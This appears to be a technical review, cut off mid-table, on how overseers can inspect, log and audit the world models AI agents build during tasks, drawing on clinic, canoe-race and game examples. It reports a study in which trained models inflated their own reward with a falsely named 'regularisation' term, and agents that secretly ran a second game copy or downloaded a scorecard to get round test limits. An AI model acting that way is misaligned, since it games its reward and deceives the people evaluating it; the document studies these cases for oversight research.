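# Overseeing the World Models That AI Agents Build While They Work

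## What agents build during a task and what overseers can see

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts its later actions based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text, including computer code and requests to use software tools. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rest of the agent is a harness, ordinary code that repeatedly assembles the prompts, keeps files and memory, carries out the tool requests and returns the results, without a person managing each step. The overseer is the person, organisation or monitoring system responsible for checking what the agent does.

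To choose well between actions, an agent needs to predict what they will lead to. A world model is anything that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and a possible action. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a system trained only to pick actions can contain an implicit world model. The broad definition is more useful for oversight because predictions in any form can shape an agent's actions.

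Agents build many of these models for a single task. An agent facing an unfamiliar booking system may write notes on how the system behaves, or a thirty-line program that imitates it, then use the notes or program to complete the task. A runtime model is a world model, or a set of predictions from one, that an agent produces during a task and for that task. It did not exist when the developers tested the agent, and it may be gone before anyone asks about it.

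### Transition functions, abstractions and rollouts

The standard way to write down a world model is as a transition function,

P(next state | state, action),

which gives the probability of each possible next state for a given present state and action. For a waiting room, with invented numbers, two lines of it might be:

```
P(3 waiting | 2 waiting, book one more now) = 0.7
P(2 waiting | 2 waiting, book one more now) = 0.3
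```

The room ends up with three people 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, the doctor finishes with someone in the meantime, so the room still holds two.

The state in this example is a single number. It leaves out who the patients are, how ill they are and whether any of them has to leave by a certain time. It is therefore an abstraction, a description that keeps some features of a situation and drops the rest. Every usable world model is an abstraction. Zhu gives the example of a weather model, which captures only the properties of the atmosphere that affect the forecast. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the trees in the background of a video game, which never move and have little to do with the value of any action. Choosing what to keep is difficult because relevance depends on the question. How ill the patients are doesn't affect how many chairs the room needs, but it determines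 who should go in first.

Agents also rarely see the state directly. A booking screen, for example, lists the appointments but doesn't show that a patient gave up and went home. Agents have to infer what they can't see from their past observations and actions, which is how Zhu formalizes the problem.

A rollout is a predicted sequence of future states, produced by repeatedly feeding a model's prediction back in as the next starting state. Planning needs rollouts because the problems caused by a booking at nine o'clock may only appear at eleven. But errors compound, so accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee an accurate sequence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the queue grows by one at each booking, and the true figure is 0.6. After one step, the model's estimate is too high by a sixth. Over five bookings, it puts the chance that the queue grows every time at 0.7⁵, or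 about 0.17, when the true chance is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so its estimate is about double the true value. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, therefore treats one-step prediction and usable multi-step simulation as separate levels of capability.

### A clinic with no predicted queue

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to reschedule a clinic with one doctor. Nine patients arrive each hour, and the doctor can see ten. The agent builds a small model in which patients arrive at even intervals, one every six minutes and forty seconds, and every consultation takes exactly six minutes. The doctor finishes with each patient forty seconds before the next one arrives, so the model predicts no waiting, and the agent recommends the schedule.

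Now keep both averages and let the arrivals and the consultation lengths vary at random. The textbook version of this situation is the M/M/1 queue: one server, arrivals that come independently of one another at a constant average rate, and service times that follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few very long). With λ for arrivals per hour and μ for capacity per hour, the mean wait before the consultation is

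W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)) = 9 / (10 × 1) = 0.9 hours,

or 54 minutes. Random arrivals alone, with consultations still fixed at six minutes, would produce half of that, 27 minutes. Booking eight patients an hour instead of nine would bring the M/M/1 figure down to 24.

These numbers are not forecasts for a real clinic. Patients with appointments arrive more regularly than the formula assumes, and the formula describes a queue that has run long enough to settle down, whereas a clinic starts each morning empty. The real wait would probably be well under 54 minutes, though it would not be zero.

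The overseer sees only the recommended schedule, a tidy list of nine names an hour. Nothing on it shows that the agent assumed even spacing. Checking the agent's code for bugs would not help either, because the model worked out the consequences of its assumptions correctly. The fault lies in what the abstraction dropped, and the place to find it is the model. (How agents come to keep one feature and drop another is a subject of its own, with dedicated designs such as the Model Synthesis Architecture, in which a language model assembles a small probabilistic model for the question at hand.)

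### Four forms of runtime model

The clinic model could have taken any of four forms.

| Form | In the clinic | When it comes into being | How long it lasts | Who could read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | A note that capacity exceeds demand, so nobody waits | As the agent writes | Until the session ends or the agent overwrites it | Anyone with the notes or the reasoning text |
| Program | A script that steps through the day | When the agent writes the code | Seconds for a throwaway script, the whole task for a saved file | Anyone with the file who reads code |
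| Learned simulator | A neural network with training on past clinic days | The network before the task, its rollouts on demand | The network across many tasks, a rollout often only until the agent picks an action | Anyone, if the predictions are words or pictures; specialists, if they are internal codes |
| Activations | Numbers inside the language model as it drafts the schedule | During each computation | Usually no longer than the request | People with access to the model's internals and tools to interpret them |

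A world model made of text is easy to overlook, even though a system can depend heavily on it. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated trial of an agent that deals with workers and shops, a language model simulates everything outside the agent, including traffic. Each call to that language model opens a new session, so its notes are its only memory. The testers supplied this world model, but an agent that works across several sessions depends on its own notes in the same way. Text can also be quite structured. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, another 2026 paper on simulated environments, has a world-model agent fill in a form for every prediction: the changes of state, the exact text the environment should return, the rules and evidence behind the prediction, a short rationale, and whatever the available material could not establish. A reader could check most of those entries individually.

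A program is more exact than a note, and a reader who has the file can inspect either one equally well. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, ran coding agents on unfamiliar puzzle games and told some of them to keep a runnable model of the game. The agent's files lasted for a whole game, but none carried over to the next. A capable agent can also keep its hypothesis in prose and write small scripts only when it needs them. Such a script may survive only as a command in the trace, the record of the run, if anyone stored it.

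Learned simulators differ from the other forms in when they are built. Developers train the network in advance on recorded examples of actions and their consequences, so only the rollout is produced during the task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe WebDreamer, a web-browsing system whose developers trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 3.1 million examples of web interaction. During a task, the agent proposes several possible clicks or entries, the simulator predicts where each would lead, and a scoring step ranks the predictions. The agent carries out the best candidate, then starts again from the new page. Anyone with access can examine the stored network, but the rejected predictions, which explain why the agent did not click elsewhere, are available only if the harness saved them.

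*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) treats simulators of this kind as external tools that an agent may call. A harness could record every call and the simulator's output, though a person could not always interpret the record. Some simulators predict observations, such as the next frame of a video, while others predict the next value of a latent representation, which is a compressed internal code. Zhu warns that such a code may not match the environment's states one to one.

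The prediction may also exist only in the language model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. If the agent writes out a schedule without using notes or scripts, any expectation about queues is somewhere in those numbers. Most organisations that use agents cannot inspect these activations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers keep the internals private.

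Real agents mix these forms. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026), at each step an agent makes a working copy of the relevant parts of its world model, reasons over the copy, and writes the revised version back. Those parts are usually spread across prompts, model weights (the numbers learned in training), databases, tools and harness code, so an overseer who finds the clinic script may still not find the reason for the six-minute consultation in it.

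### Inspecting, logging and auditing

Inspecting a runtime model means reading it, logging it means saving a copy, and auditing it means testing it against a standard. An engineer who opens the clinic script while the agent is running and notices the fixed consultation length has inspected it. A harness that stores the script, its inputs and its output has logged it, even if nobody reads them. An auditor also needs a criterion, such as a rule that the mean wait must stay under 20 minutes, and evidence to compare with it, such as last month's waiting times.

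This usage follows established practice in computer security. The *audit* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets set criteria. An older NIST handbook chapter, *Audit Trails*, distinguishes the trail, a series of records of computer events, from auditing, which is review and analysis. An agent's log can be complete and still unreadable in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes auditability, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct what an agent decided and did, from legibility, meaning that people can understand it.

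Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "auditing" more broadly, to mean outside verification of an AI developer's safety claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against standards. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor could make the same error at the clinic by examining only the queue model, which may pass every test and yet have had no influence on the schedule.

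How much overseers can see varies across current products. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025, ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

### What testing before deployment can cover

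Developers can learn something about the models an agent tends to build by testing it before release. Suppose an agent produced sound queue models for 98 of 100 test clinics. That is good evidence about the agent, but the manager of a particular clinic can't use it to tell whether the model behind Tuesday's schedule is one of the bad ones. That model depends on data and instructions the agent had not received when it was tested, and nobody could inspect the script before the agent wrote it.

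A learned simulator is a partial exception because the network exists before the task, so developers can measure its errors in advance. But the agent generates rollouts during the task, and there are too many possible ones to test beforehand. With ten options at each of ten steps, an agent could simulate any of ten billion sequences from a single starting point.

Whole agents are rarely tested. Only four of the agents in the index had a published safety document specific to the agent rather than its underlying language model. Casper and Mindermann conclude that approval for deployment cannot be a one-time decision, because agents work on open-ended tasks, accumulate memory, and may stop behaving as they did when they passed testing. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change. Findings about a runtime model can become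 outdated much sooner, since the agent may discard that model and write another within the hour.

### Two opposed expectations

Many researchers expect external models to make agents easier to oversee. Upreti and colleagues recommend moving the scattered pieces out of the language model and into explicit structures that software can query, check and update. They also predict, but have not tested, that agents with explicit models will do better on measures such as consistency over time and revision after failure, even where overall success rates are equal. Chu and colleagues similarly argue that people can directly inspect and modify the governing principles of a symbolic model, while those of a neural network are implicit. In the clinic, a reviewer with the script only needs to find the line that sets the interval between patients.

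The opposing view is that external models move more decisions out of sight. An agent that reasons about the clinic in prose may well write "assuming patients arrive evenly", and a monitor that reads the prose can catch it. If the agent uses a script instead, the assumption becomes a constant in a file, and the reasoning text contains only the result, a simulated wait of zero, which looks like a finding. The harness may not catch the assumption either. In Rodionov's experiments, the controlling program tracked progress in the game but never assessed the content or quality of the agent's model. Good security practice can also make oversight harder. Casper and Mindermann advise cloud platforms to clear each session's state and memory when it ends, which would delete the clinic script unless a log had already captured it. And as chains of actions grow longer, people cannot approve every step,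 so more of these choices go unreviewed.

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers can check. If agents often act against their own written models, or if the files seldom remain after the task, the case for using external models to aid oversight is much weaker. If an overseer can recover a model's assumptions from ordinary records with little effort, there is much less reason to worry about hidden decisions.

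## How an agent chooses what to include in a model

An agent that builds a model for a task has to choose which facts to include, and the clinic script went wrong at that step, before it made any predictions. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of this choice from cognitive science. The researchers wanted to explain how people reason about unfamiliar situations, and they implemented their hypothesis as a working system, the Model Synthesis Architecture. A language model gathers facts that may matter and writes a small program about the situation, and a standard statistical procedure then draws conclusions from the program. Tenenbaum (2026), a member of the team, calls the approach "still preliminary" in *Language Is Not All You Need*. Ordinary software agents need not follow these stages,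 but they have to make the same choices, often in one step that leaves much less to inspect.

### Two approximations and a score

Write τ for the task, K for everything the reasoner knows and A for the possible answers. The ideal result is P(A | τ, K), the probability of each answer given the task and all background knowledge. Computing it is usually far too expensive, and most of K has no bearing on any one question. The architecture therefore makes two replacements:

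P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

The first step replaces all background knowledge, K, with a relevant subset, K′. The second replaces the task, τ, and K′ with a small model, M. The last expression contains neither τ nor K, so M must already include anything that should affect the answer.

Nothing guarantees that either approximation is close. To pick a model, the system generates k candidates and keeps the one with the highest score:

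M* = argmax Φ(Mᵢ, τ), for i = 1, …, k

Φ can be any function that rates how useful a model would be for the task. Wong and colleagues suggest one that weighs expected accuracy against the amount of computation needed to get the answer. Their prototype uses simpler scores. A language model rates the output of the early stages, and the finished program only has to run. Accuracy would be hard to score because the system does not have the right answers to compare with.

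### A canoe race in five stages

In the paper's example, Val and Gale lose a canoe race to Sam and Kay, then Val and Harper beat Sam and Ness. The task description adds only that the result depends on rowing speed, which depends on strength and effort. The questions are how strong Sam is compared with 100 other athletes and how hard Sam tried in the first race.

**Parsing.** The language model translates each sentence into a line of code. The first result becomes

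```
condition(lost({team1: ['val', 'gale'], team2: ['sam', 'kay'], race: 1}))
```

The word `condition` restricts the program to cases where the statement holds. The questions become `query` lines in the same way. At this point `lost` is only a name, because no code yet defines what losing a race involves. The prototype made one parse per run.

**Retrieving background knowledge.** Next, the language model writes down in English what the task description leaves out: strength varies widely between athletes, stronger athletes tend to try harder, and a team's speed is the average of its rowers' speeds. The prototype wrote eight versions and kept the one a language model scored highest.

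**Drawing the dependency graph.** Each version comes with a list of which variables depend on which, and the system scores the two together. For the canoe race it amounts to this:

```
strength                -> effort
strength, effort        -> rowing speed
rowing speeds of a team -> team speed
speeds of both teams    -> winner
```

**Writing the program.** The language model turns the description and the graph into a program in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, where a variable can be a random draw instead of a fixed value. The program defines every name from the parsing stage. For example, one function draws an athlete's strength and another draws the effort in a given race. The system accepts the first program that compiles and returns answers.

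The computer now estimates Sam's strength by rejection sampling. It simulates tournaments by drawing a strength and an effort for everyone and working out who wins, and it discards any tournament whose results differ from the two observed ones. The answer is the distribution of Sam's strength across the tournaments it keeps, of which there are 1,000 per run in the first two experiments. It uses the same tournaments to estimate Sam's effort and forecast any third race, so all the answers are consistent with one another.

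### How closely the models matched people

Wong and colleagues tested the system against human judgements in three experiments, giving participants less and less help with what was relevant.

| Experiment | Participants | Stories | What participants read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78 | 18 | A full description of the variables and how they interact |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | The names of the main variables, without the details |
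| 3 | 20 who wrote new facts, 20 others who judged | 9 | As in experiment 2, plus one new fact per story |

The stories covered tug-of-war, canoe racing and, in the first two experiments, biathlon. Each came with eight questions about strengths, efforts (or shooting accuracy) and future matches, and participants clicked five times on a scale for each answer to show how unsure they were. For the third experiment, the first group wrote 81 comments that would change their own predictions, such as that an athlete had taken an energy drink or pulled a muscle. The researchers kept nine of these comments.

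The researchers ran the system ten times per story, with Llama-3.1-70B as its language model. They compared it with the same model answering directly and with that model reasoning in words before answering. In the first two experiments, they also compared it with programs they had written by hand for each sport. They could not use those programs in the third experiment because the programs had no variable for an energy drink.

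Overall, the synthesised programs matched people's answers better than the language model did on its own, with the largest gap in the third experiment. In biathlon the two did about equally well. The language model's answers tended to shift too far after surprising results, so one unexpected loss could reverse its estimate of who was stronger. But the human answers were noisy, and Llama-3.1-70B is now an old model. Wong and colleagues did not test the leading reasoning models of the time, which they expected to be better at answering the questions and writing the programs, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

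The bigger limitation for an overseer is that the experiments did not measure whether the programs were accurate. The athletes are fictional and Sam has no true strength, so a good match means that the system reaches conclusions similar to people's, possibly by leaving out the same things.

The system was also too consistent. Its average answers in the first experiment predicted those in the second almost perfectly for some kinds of question, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.76 and 1.0. People's answers shifted more, especially for canoe racing, apparently because they filled the gaps differently. The researchers suspect that the system kept producing similar models. If so, an overseer who reruns the synthesis ten times and gets matching answers learns little about omissions, because all ten programs may lack the same variable.

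### Usefulness against complexity

People also leave things out when they plan, and Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, worked out what a sensible trade-off would look like. They describe a simplified view of a task as a set c of cause-and-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops you". The best plan according to that view is π_c, and the value of the representation is

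VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c), with C(c) = |c|

U(π_c) is the utility of carrying out the plan in the real task, which includes everything the simplified view ignores. C(c) is a penalty for complexity, here the number of relationships in the set.

Their illustration is a person who wants to move a coffee table. If the person's view of the room includes the effect of pulling the table but not the couch behind them, the plan looks fine and ends in a stumble. With invented numbers, the trade-off might look like this:

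| Relationships included | Utility the plan predicts | Utility in the real room | Cost | VOR | Score using the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Table, couch | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Table, couch, lamp in the far corner | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

By the formula, the person should think about the couch and ignore the lamp.

To test whether people do something similar, Ho and colleagues had 161 participants steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. Participants then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the formula predicted their ratings. In another set of mazes, some obstacles mattered for the plan but lay far from the best route, and the formula also predicted which of these obstacles people could later recall. It still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for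 the memories of people who had only seen the same patterns or had followed a trail of breadcrumbs along someone else's route, so looking at the maze or moving through it did not fully explain the result.

The mazes were easier than most real tasks in that participants could see every obstacle, so the researchers had a complete list of what a person might leave out. They could compute the formula's predictions by trying all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of obstacles and testing each resulting plan in the true maze. Ho and colleagues do not suggest that people do this, and they leave open how people find good simplifications. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs less computation. A simulation already under way guides where a person looks next, and the person adds any relevant objects found there to the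 model for the rest of the simulation. Their computer implementation made useful predictions while including only a small share of the objects.

An AI agent has a harder problem than either account describes, because U(π_c) depends on what happens in the real task and the agent has to choose its model before acting. If it uses the model's own prediction instead, the scores are those in the last column of the table, where leaving out the couch scores highest. The omission reduces the cost by one unit, and the model also fails to predict the stumble that would have lowered its score. Wong and colleagues' prototype avoids this problem because its scores do not use predicted utility. But those scores are a language model's ratings of a description, which are only an indirect sign of whether the resulting program will be useful.

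### Where a variable can drop out

Each stage of the canoe-race pipeline can lose a variable, and finding the loss takes different material each time.

| Stage | How a variable gets lost | What an inspector needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing | The code leaves out part of a sentence | The original wording next to the code |
| Background knowledge | The chosen description never mentions the variable | All the descriptions, their scores and the scoring instructions |
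| Dependency graph | The variable is there but has no link to the outcome | The graph and the description that came with it |
| Program | The code drops or simplifies something in the description | The description, the full program with its helper functions, and any failed versions |
| Inference | Too few samples can miss rare cases, and nothing restores a missing variable | The settings, the number of samples and the full spread of answers |

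The paper shows some of these losses. One participant wrote that Kay had slept badly and could barely stay awake during the race. Wong and colleagues print two parses of this, one with both facts and one with only the bad night's sleep. When they read the generated programs, they also found that some did not average the rowers' speeds, although the description called for an average. If such a program adds the speeds instead, the mistake can change the winner only when the teams differ in size.

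More serious omissions involved time. A pulled shoulder should weaken an athlete in later matches, but the programs often got this wrong until the researchers supplied functions for reasoning about earlier and later events. The language model could rearrange the pieces in its examples but was poor at inventing new ones. An inspector who saw only the final program would have trouble telling whether the system had overlooked the injury's lasting effect or had described it correctly but failed to code it.

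Later stages can restore some details that earlier stages dropped, because each stage receives the original task as well as the output so far. For example, neither of the printed parses about the shoulder records that it limited the athlete afterwards, but the background description includes this.

Once the program is complete, inference cannot do the same. Suppose half of all rowers are strong and half are weak, that strong rowers lose 20% of their races and weak ones 80%, and that Sam loses. A model with only these variables puts the probability that Sam is strong at

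0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

and the chance that Sam wins the next race at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The two answers fit together. But suppose Sam had a stomach virus, and sick rowers lose 90% of the time whether they are strong or weak. The loss then carries no information about strength. The probability that Sam is strong should stay at 0.5, as should the chance that Sam, once healthy, wins the next race. Taking a million samples instead of a thousand would only bring the first model's estimate closer to 0.2. A check for consistent answers would pass it as well.

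The test for accepting a program does little to prevent this. It catches a program that fails to define a name from the parsing stage, because that program can't run, but a program with no variable for illness still runs if the parser's output never mentioned illness. Some omissions also make rejection sampling faster. In the shoulder example, the program gives each athlete a 5% chance of pulling the muscle in a match. When the program has to match the fact that Kay pulled it, the computer discards about 19 of every 20 simulated tournaments for that reason alone. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in the third experiment because of the computing time. If a system scored models partly on speed, as their general formula allows, leaving the injury out would improve a model's score for speed.

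*RefineStat* (2025) describes a system that applies stricter tests. Small language models write statistical programs, which must then pass standard reliability checks. If a program fails, the system rewrites its starting assumptions or the part that links the variables to the data. The checks can catch a badly behaved program, but a model that lacks an important variable may still pass them.

The rejected candidates would help an inspector most at the background stage, where the prototype discards seven of eight descriptions. If one of the seven mentioned illness, the system had that variable available but chose a description without it, so the scoring needs attention. If none did, the problem is in what the language model retrieved. The scores would also help, because if the chosen description won narrowly, a slightly different prompt might have produced a different model. Agents have little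 reason to keep the candidates or scores once they have an answer. Tenenbaum considers it an advantage that such models are "cheap enough to cast aside".

### Whether readable code is enough

The programs in the paper give reasons to doubt that an overseer would understand a model, even with the descriptions, the graph and a short program with sensible English names.

In one story, Quinn was new to canoe racing. The background description reasonably stated that an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong". The program left out the "probably" and defined an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength both fall below set thresholds. Given that Quinn is inexperienced, the program has to infer that Quinn is weak and made little effort, and it cannot represent a strong beginner with poor technique. The definition is a one-line function with an accurate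 English name, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem.

In the shoulder program, a comment says the injury affects only matches after the one in which it happened. But the line below calls a helper function named `any_previous_time_inclusive`, and "inclusive" suggests that the match of the injury counts too. A reader has to look up the helper to check. The paper's diagram of the canoe race also contains a mistake, probably made in drawing the diagram and not by the system. The question is about Sam's strength, but the query beside it is about Robin, who rows in neither race. A program with that query would still run, but it would estimate the strength of an athlete it has no information about.

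These are honest mistakes, but training can also produce misleading code. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a small language model to write probabilistic programs about sets of three yes-or-no values. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that each program reported for the data. A true probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0, but some programs scored 20, the most the researchers allowed. These programs added a bonus to their own score, sometimes under a name such as "regularisation", which normally means a method for keeping a model simple. In one program printed in the paper, the "regularisation" line adds about 138 points when the estimated probability of a yes is exactly one half, whatever the data.

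A rough automatic check flagged such cheating in fewer than 1% of programs from seven models that had not had this training. The finding is a reason not to trust Φ in a system whose developers have trained it to get high values of Φ. It does not count against the programs from Wong and colleagues' prototype, because that prototype was not trained to raise its scores.

A careful reader can catch this kind of fault, because the bonus is a line in the file, and software can catch it too. Karwowski and colleagues' test checks whether the probabilities that a program gives to all eight possible sets of data add up to 1, as they must. A separate checker, which looks for forbidden constructions, rejected all 20 of the cheating programs they selected. Omissions are harder for either a reader or software to find, because there is no line to notice. A canoe-race program with no variable for illness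 would still give probabilities that add up to 1, because it is a valid model of races in which nobody falls ill.

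## World models written as programs

The canoe-race programs described fictional athletes, so nobody could compare them with real results. But an agent working in a game or a piece of software can record its actions and their results, write a program that predicts what each action will do, and run the recorded actions through the program to see whether the results match. This replay check can show that a program is wrong, and often at which step, but not that it is right about situations the agent has never been in. An overseer who has the program and the recording can repeat the check.

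### The loop from observation to action

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) describe the basic procedure in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* and test it on small grid worlds such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

1. Observe. The agent starts with random actions. For each one it stores the state before, the action, the state after, the reward and whether the episode ended.
2. Write. After at least ten actions, a language model reads a sample of the records and writes two Python functions. One predicts the next state and the other predicts the reward.
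3. Replay. The system runs every stored action through the functions and compares the predictions with the records.
4. Repair. It sends mismatches back to the language model, which revises the code. After 50 attempts the system settles for the best program so far.
5. Plan. A standard search algorithm tries out sequences of actions inside the program.
6. Act. The agent takes the first action of the plan in the real environment and records the result. A wrong prediction sends it back to step 4.

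The replay step requires, for every record,

T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

where T̂ and R̂ are the two functions, s and s′ are the states before and after action a, r is the reward, and d marks whether the episode ended.

When there are only a few records, many programs fit them. Tang and colleagues choose between these programs by adding a second condition, which they call optimism under uncertainty. The program must predict that some sequence of actions reaches the goal and earns a positive reward. If the task is to open a door with a key and the agent has never found the key, the language model may write a reward function that gives a reward for touching the key. The model has invented this reward, but it gives the agent something to try, and the outcome goes into the records. A reviewer should therefore expect the program to contain some lines that no observation supports and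 that were included because they make success look possible.

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, started from existing recordings of 18 control and physics environments, usually ten runs of each. Their system grows a tree of programs. At each branch the language model writes new lines, corrects a wrong prediction or fixes a crash, and the search favours branches with high accuracy. They define accuracy over N recorded transitions as

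A = (1/N) Σ (⅓[state correct] + ⅓[reward correct] + ⅓[ending correct])

where each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. A program that got every reward and ending right but every next state wrong would score 0.67, so a reviewer needs the three parts separately. The finished code ran between ten thousand and a million times faster than a language model predicting the same steps. That is a good reason to want a program even if nobody intends to read it.

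Both systems write a single program that has to cover everything. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the job among hundreds of short ones. One might contain the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another the rule that pressing left moves the player left at a certain speed. The system turns each program's output into a probability distribution over what happens next and multiplies the distributions:

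p(o′ | h, a) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h, a)^θᵢ

Here o′ is the next observation, h the history so far, a the action and θᵢ the weight of program i. A program whose rule doesn't apply spreads its probability evenly, so it leaves the result unchanged. The system fits the weights to the recorded observations and deletes programs with very low weights.

The method worked in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must make a long series of precise moves before it scores any points. The agent built its model from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, with separate software turning each frame into a list of objects. The model was good enough for the agent to plan a route to the key. No other method in the comparison reached the key, including a standard learning algorithm after 20 million steps.

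These models can exceed 4,000 lines. Each rule is easy to read, but the weights matter as much as the rules. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that the player dies and another gives 40%. With weights of 2 and 1, the combined figure is

0.9² × 0.4 / (0.9² × 0.4 + 0.1² × 0.6) ≈ 0.98

With weights of 0.2 and 1, it is about 0.51, although the code of both programs is the same.

### Games, a coffee shop and robots

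*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied the approach to ten games, four of them invented for the study so that the language model could not have seen them in training. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five matches, then wrote a program. The researchers turned every recorded transition into pass-or-fail tests and fed the failures back until the program passed them all or the budget ran out. A planner then chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising ones. With 1,000 simulations per move, the program and planner together beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten games.

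The researchers then tested the programs on 10,000 transitions from new games. The programs remained highly accurate in games where both players could see everything, but the results were more mixed in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards.

| Game | Correct on the recordings used for repair | Correct on new test games | Correct in matches against Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
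| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 90.4% |

In three of the four games where the programs passed every recorded test, they failed some new ones. For gin rummy, which has a scoring phase with several steps, the budget of 500 language-model calls ran out before a program passed every recorded test. The drop in accuracy from recorded to new tests was larger in a harder version of the experiment, where the recordings never revealed the hidden information, even after the game. In that version, the language model also had to write a function that works out what the hidden information might be. For the bargaining game, this function passed all its tests on the recordings but only 67% of its tests on new games.

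*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models businesses using code for effects that are certain, such as the price of a new oven, and a graph of probabilistic dependencies for random ones, such as how many customers turn up. It accepts a repair to the code only if the repair also improves predictions on a separate set of transitions, which guards against fixes that suit one record and break others. In a simulated coffee shop, the first graph left the milk stock unconnected. The final graph included a link missing from the written description, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers that day, but also a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. A person who knows coffee shops could quickly spot the false link. With this graph, the planner finished 50 days with an average budget of 9,951. When the model treated the random variables as independent,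 the average was 4,853 and the shop sometimes went bankrupt.

Long programs are tiring to read, and a second, coarser layer may help. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes high-level operators, such as "open door", with the conditions and effects of each. The agent plans with these operators first, then uses a Python transition function to find the individual moves. A reviewer could start with the short list of operators, but would also have to check the functions the agent writes to test whether a condition such as "door unlocked" holds in the actual state.

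An agent can also experiment with an environment without leaving a world model behind. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents access to 28 simulated robot environments and $20 of model usage per run. Each agent wrote a program, which the researchers froze and tested on 100 new instances. In the 16 environments that came with a hand-engineered planner, the planners succeeded 47% of the time. The agents' programs averaged 95% with GPT-6 Astra, 82% with Claude Opus 5 and 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

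These programs take in the state and return an action. They may contain a transition function but don't have to, and some only adapt a fixed sequence of movements to the objects present. In the logs, agents run experiments to calibrate physical models, but their findings may appear in the final code only as an unexplained number. Merler and colleagues asked the agents to save a version in git, a system for tracking changes to files, before every test. An overseer can therefore follow how the program changed, but the predictions behind each change may not be recorded.

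### Four agents on 25 puzzle games

All these comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much a capable coding agent gains from keeping a program. This matters for oversight because if the program makes the agent better, developers will want one for that reason alone, and overseers will then be able to inspect it.

The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and how to win. The score, out of 100, is higher when the agent completes levels in few actions compared with people who are new to the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a Python model of each game, replayed its past actions, simplified the code and planned with it. The agent averaged 58.12 with GPT-5.5 and 41.29 with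 GPT-5.4 on the 25 public games, but the results don't show which of these steps helped.

Rodionov's work also revealed a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's saved model. In early versions of the test set-up, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there without penalty. Another seems to have found the game's real name and downloaded a scorecard or related material. Simpler agents with fewer constraints were more likely to use such workarounds. An agent that runs a second copy of the game has a better simulator than the model in its files, so the files no longer explain its moves. Rodionov blocked these workarounds before collecting the published scores.

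In July 2026 Rodionov followed up with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. It compared four variants of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

| Variant | What the agent has to keep | Extra help |
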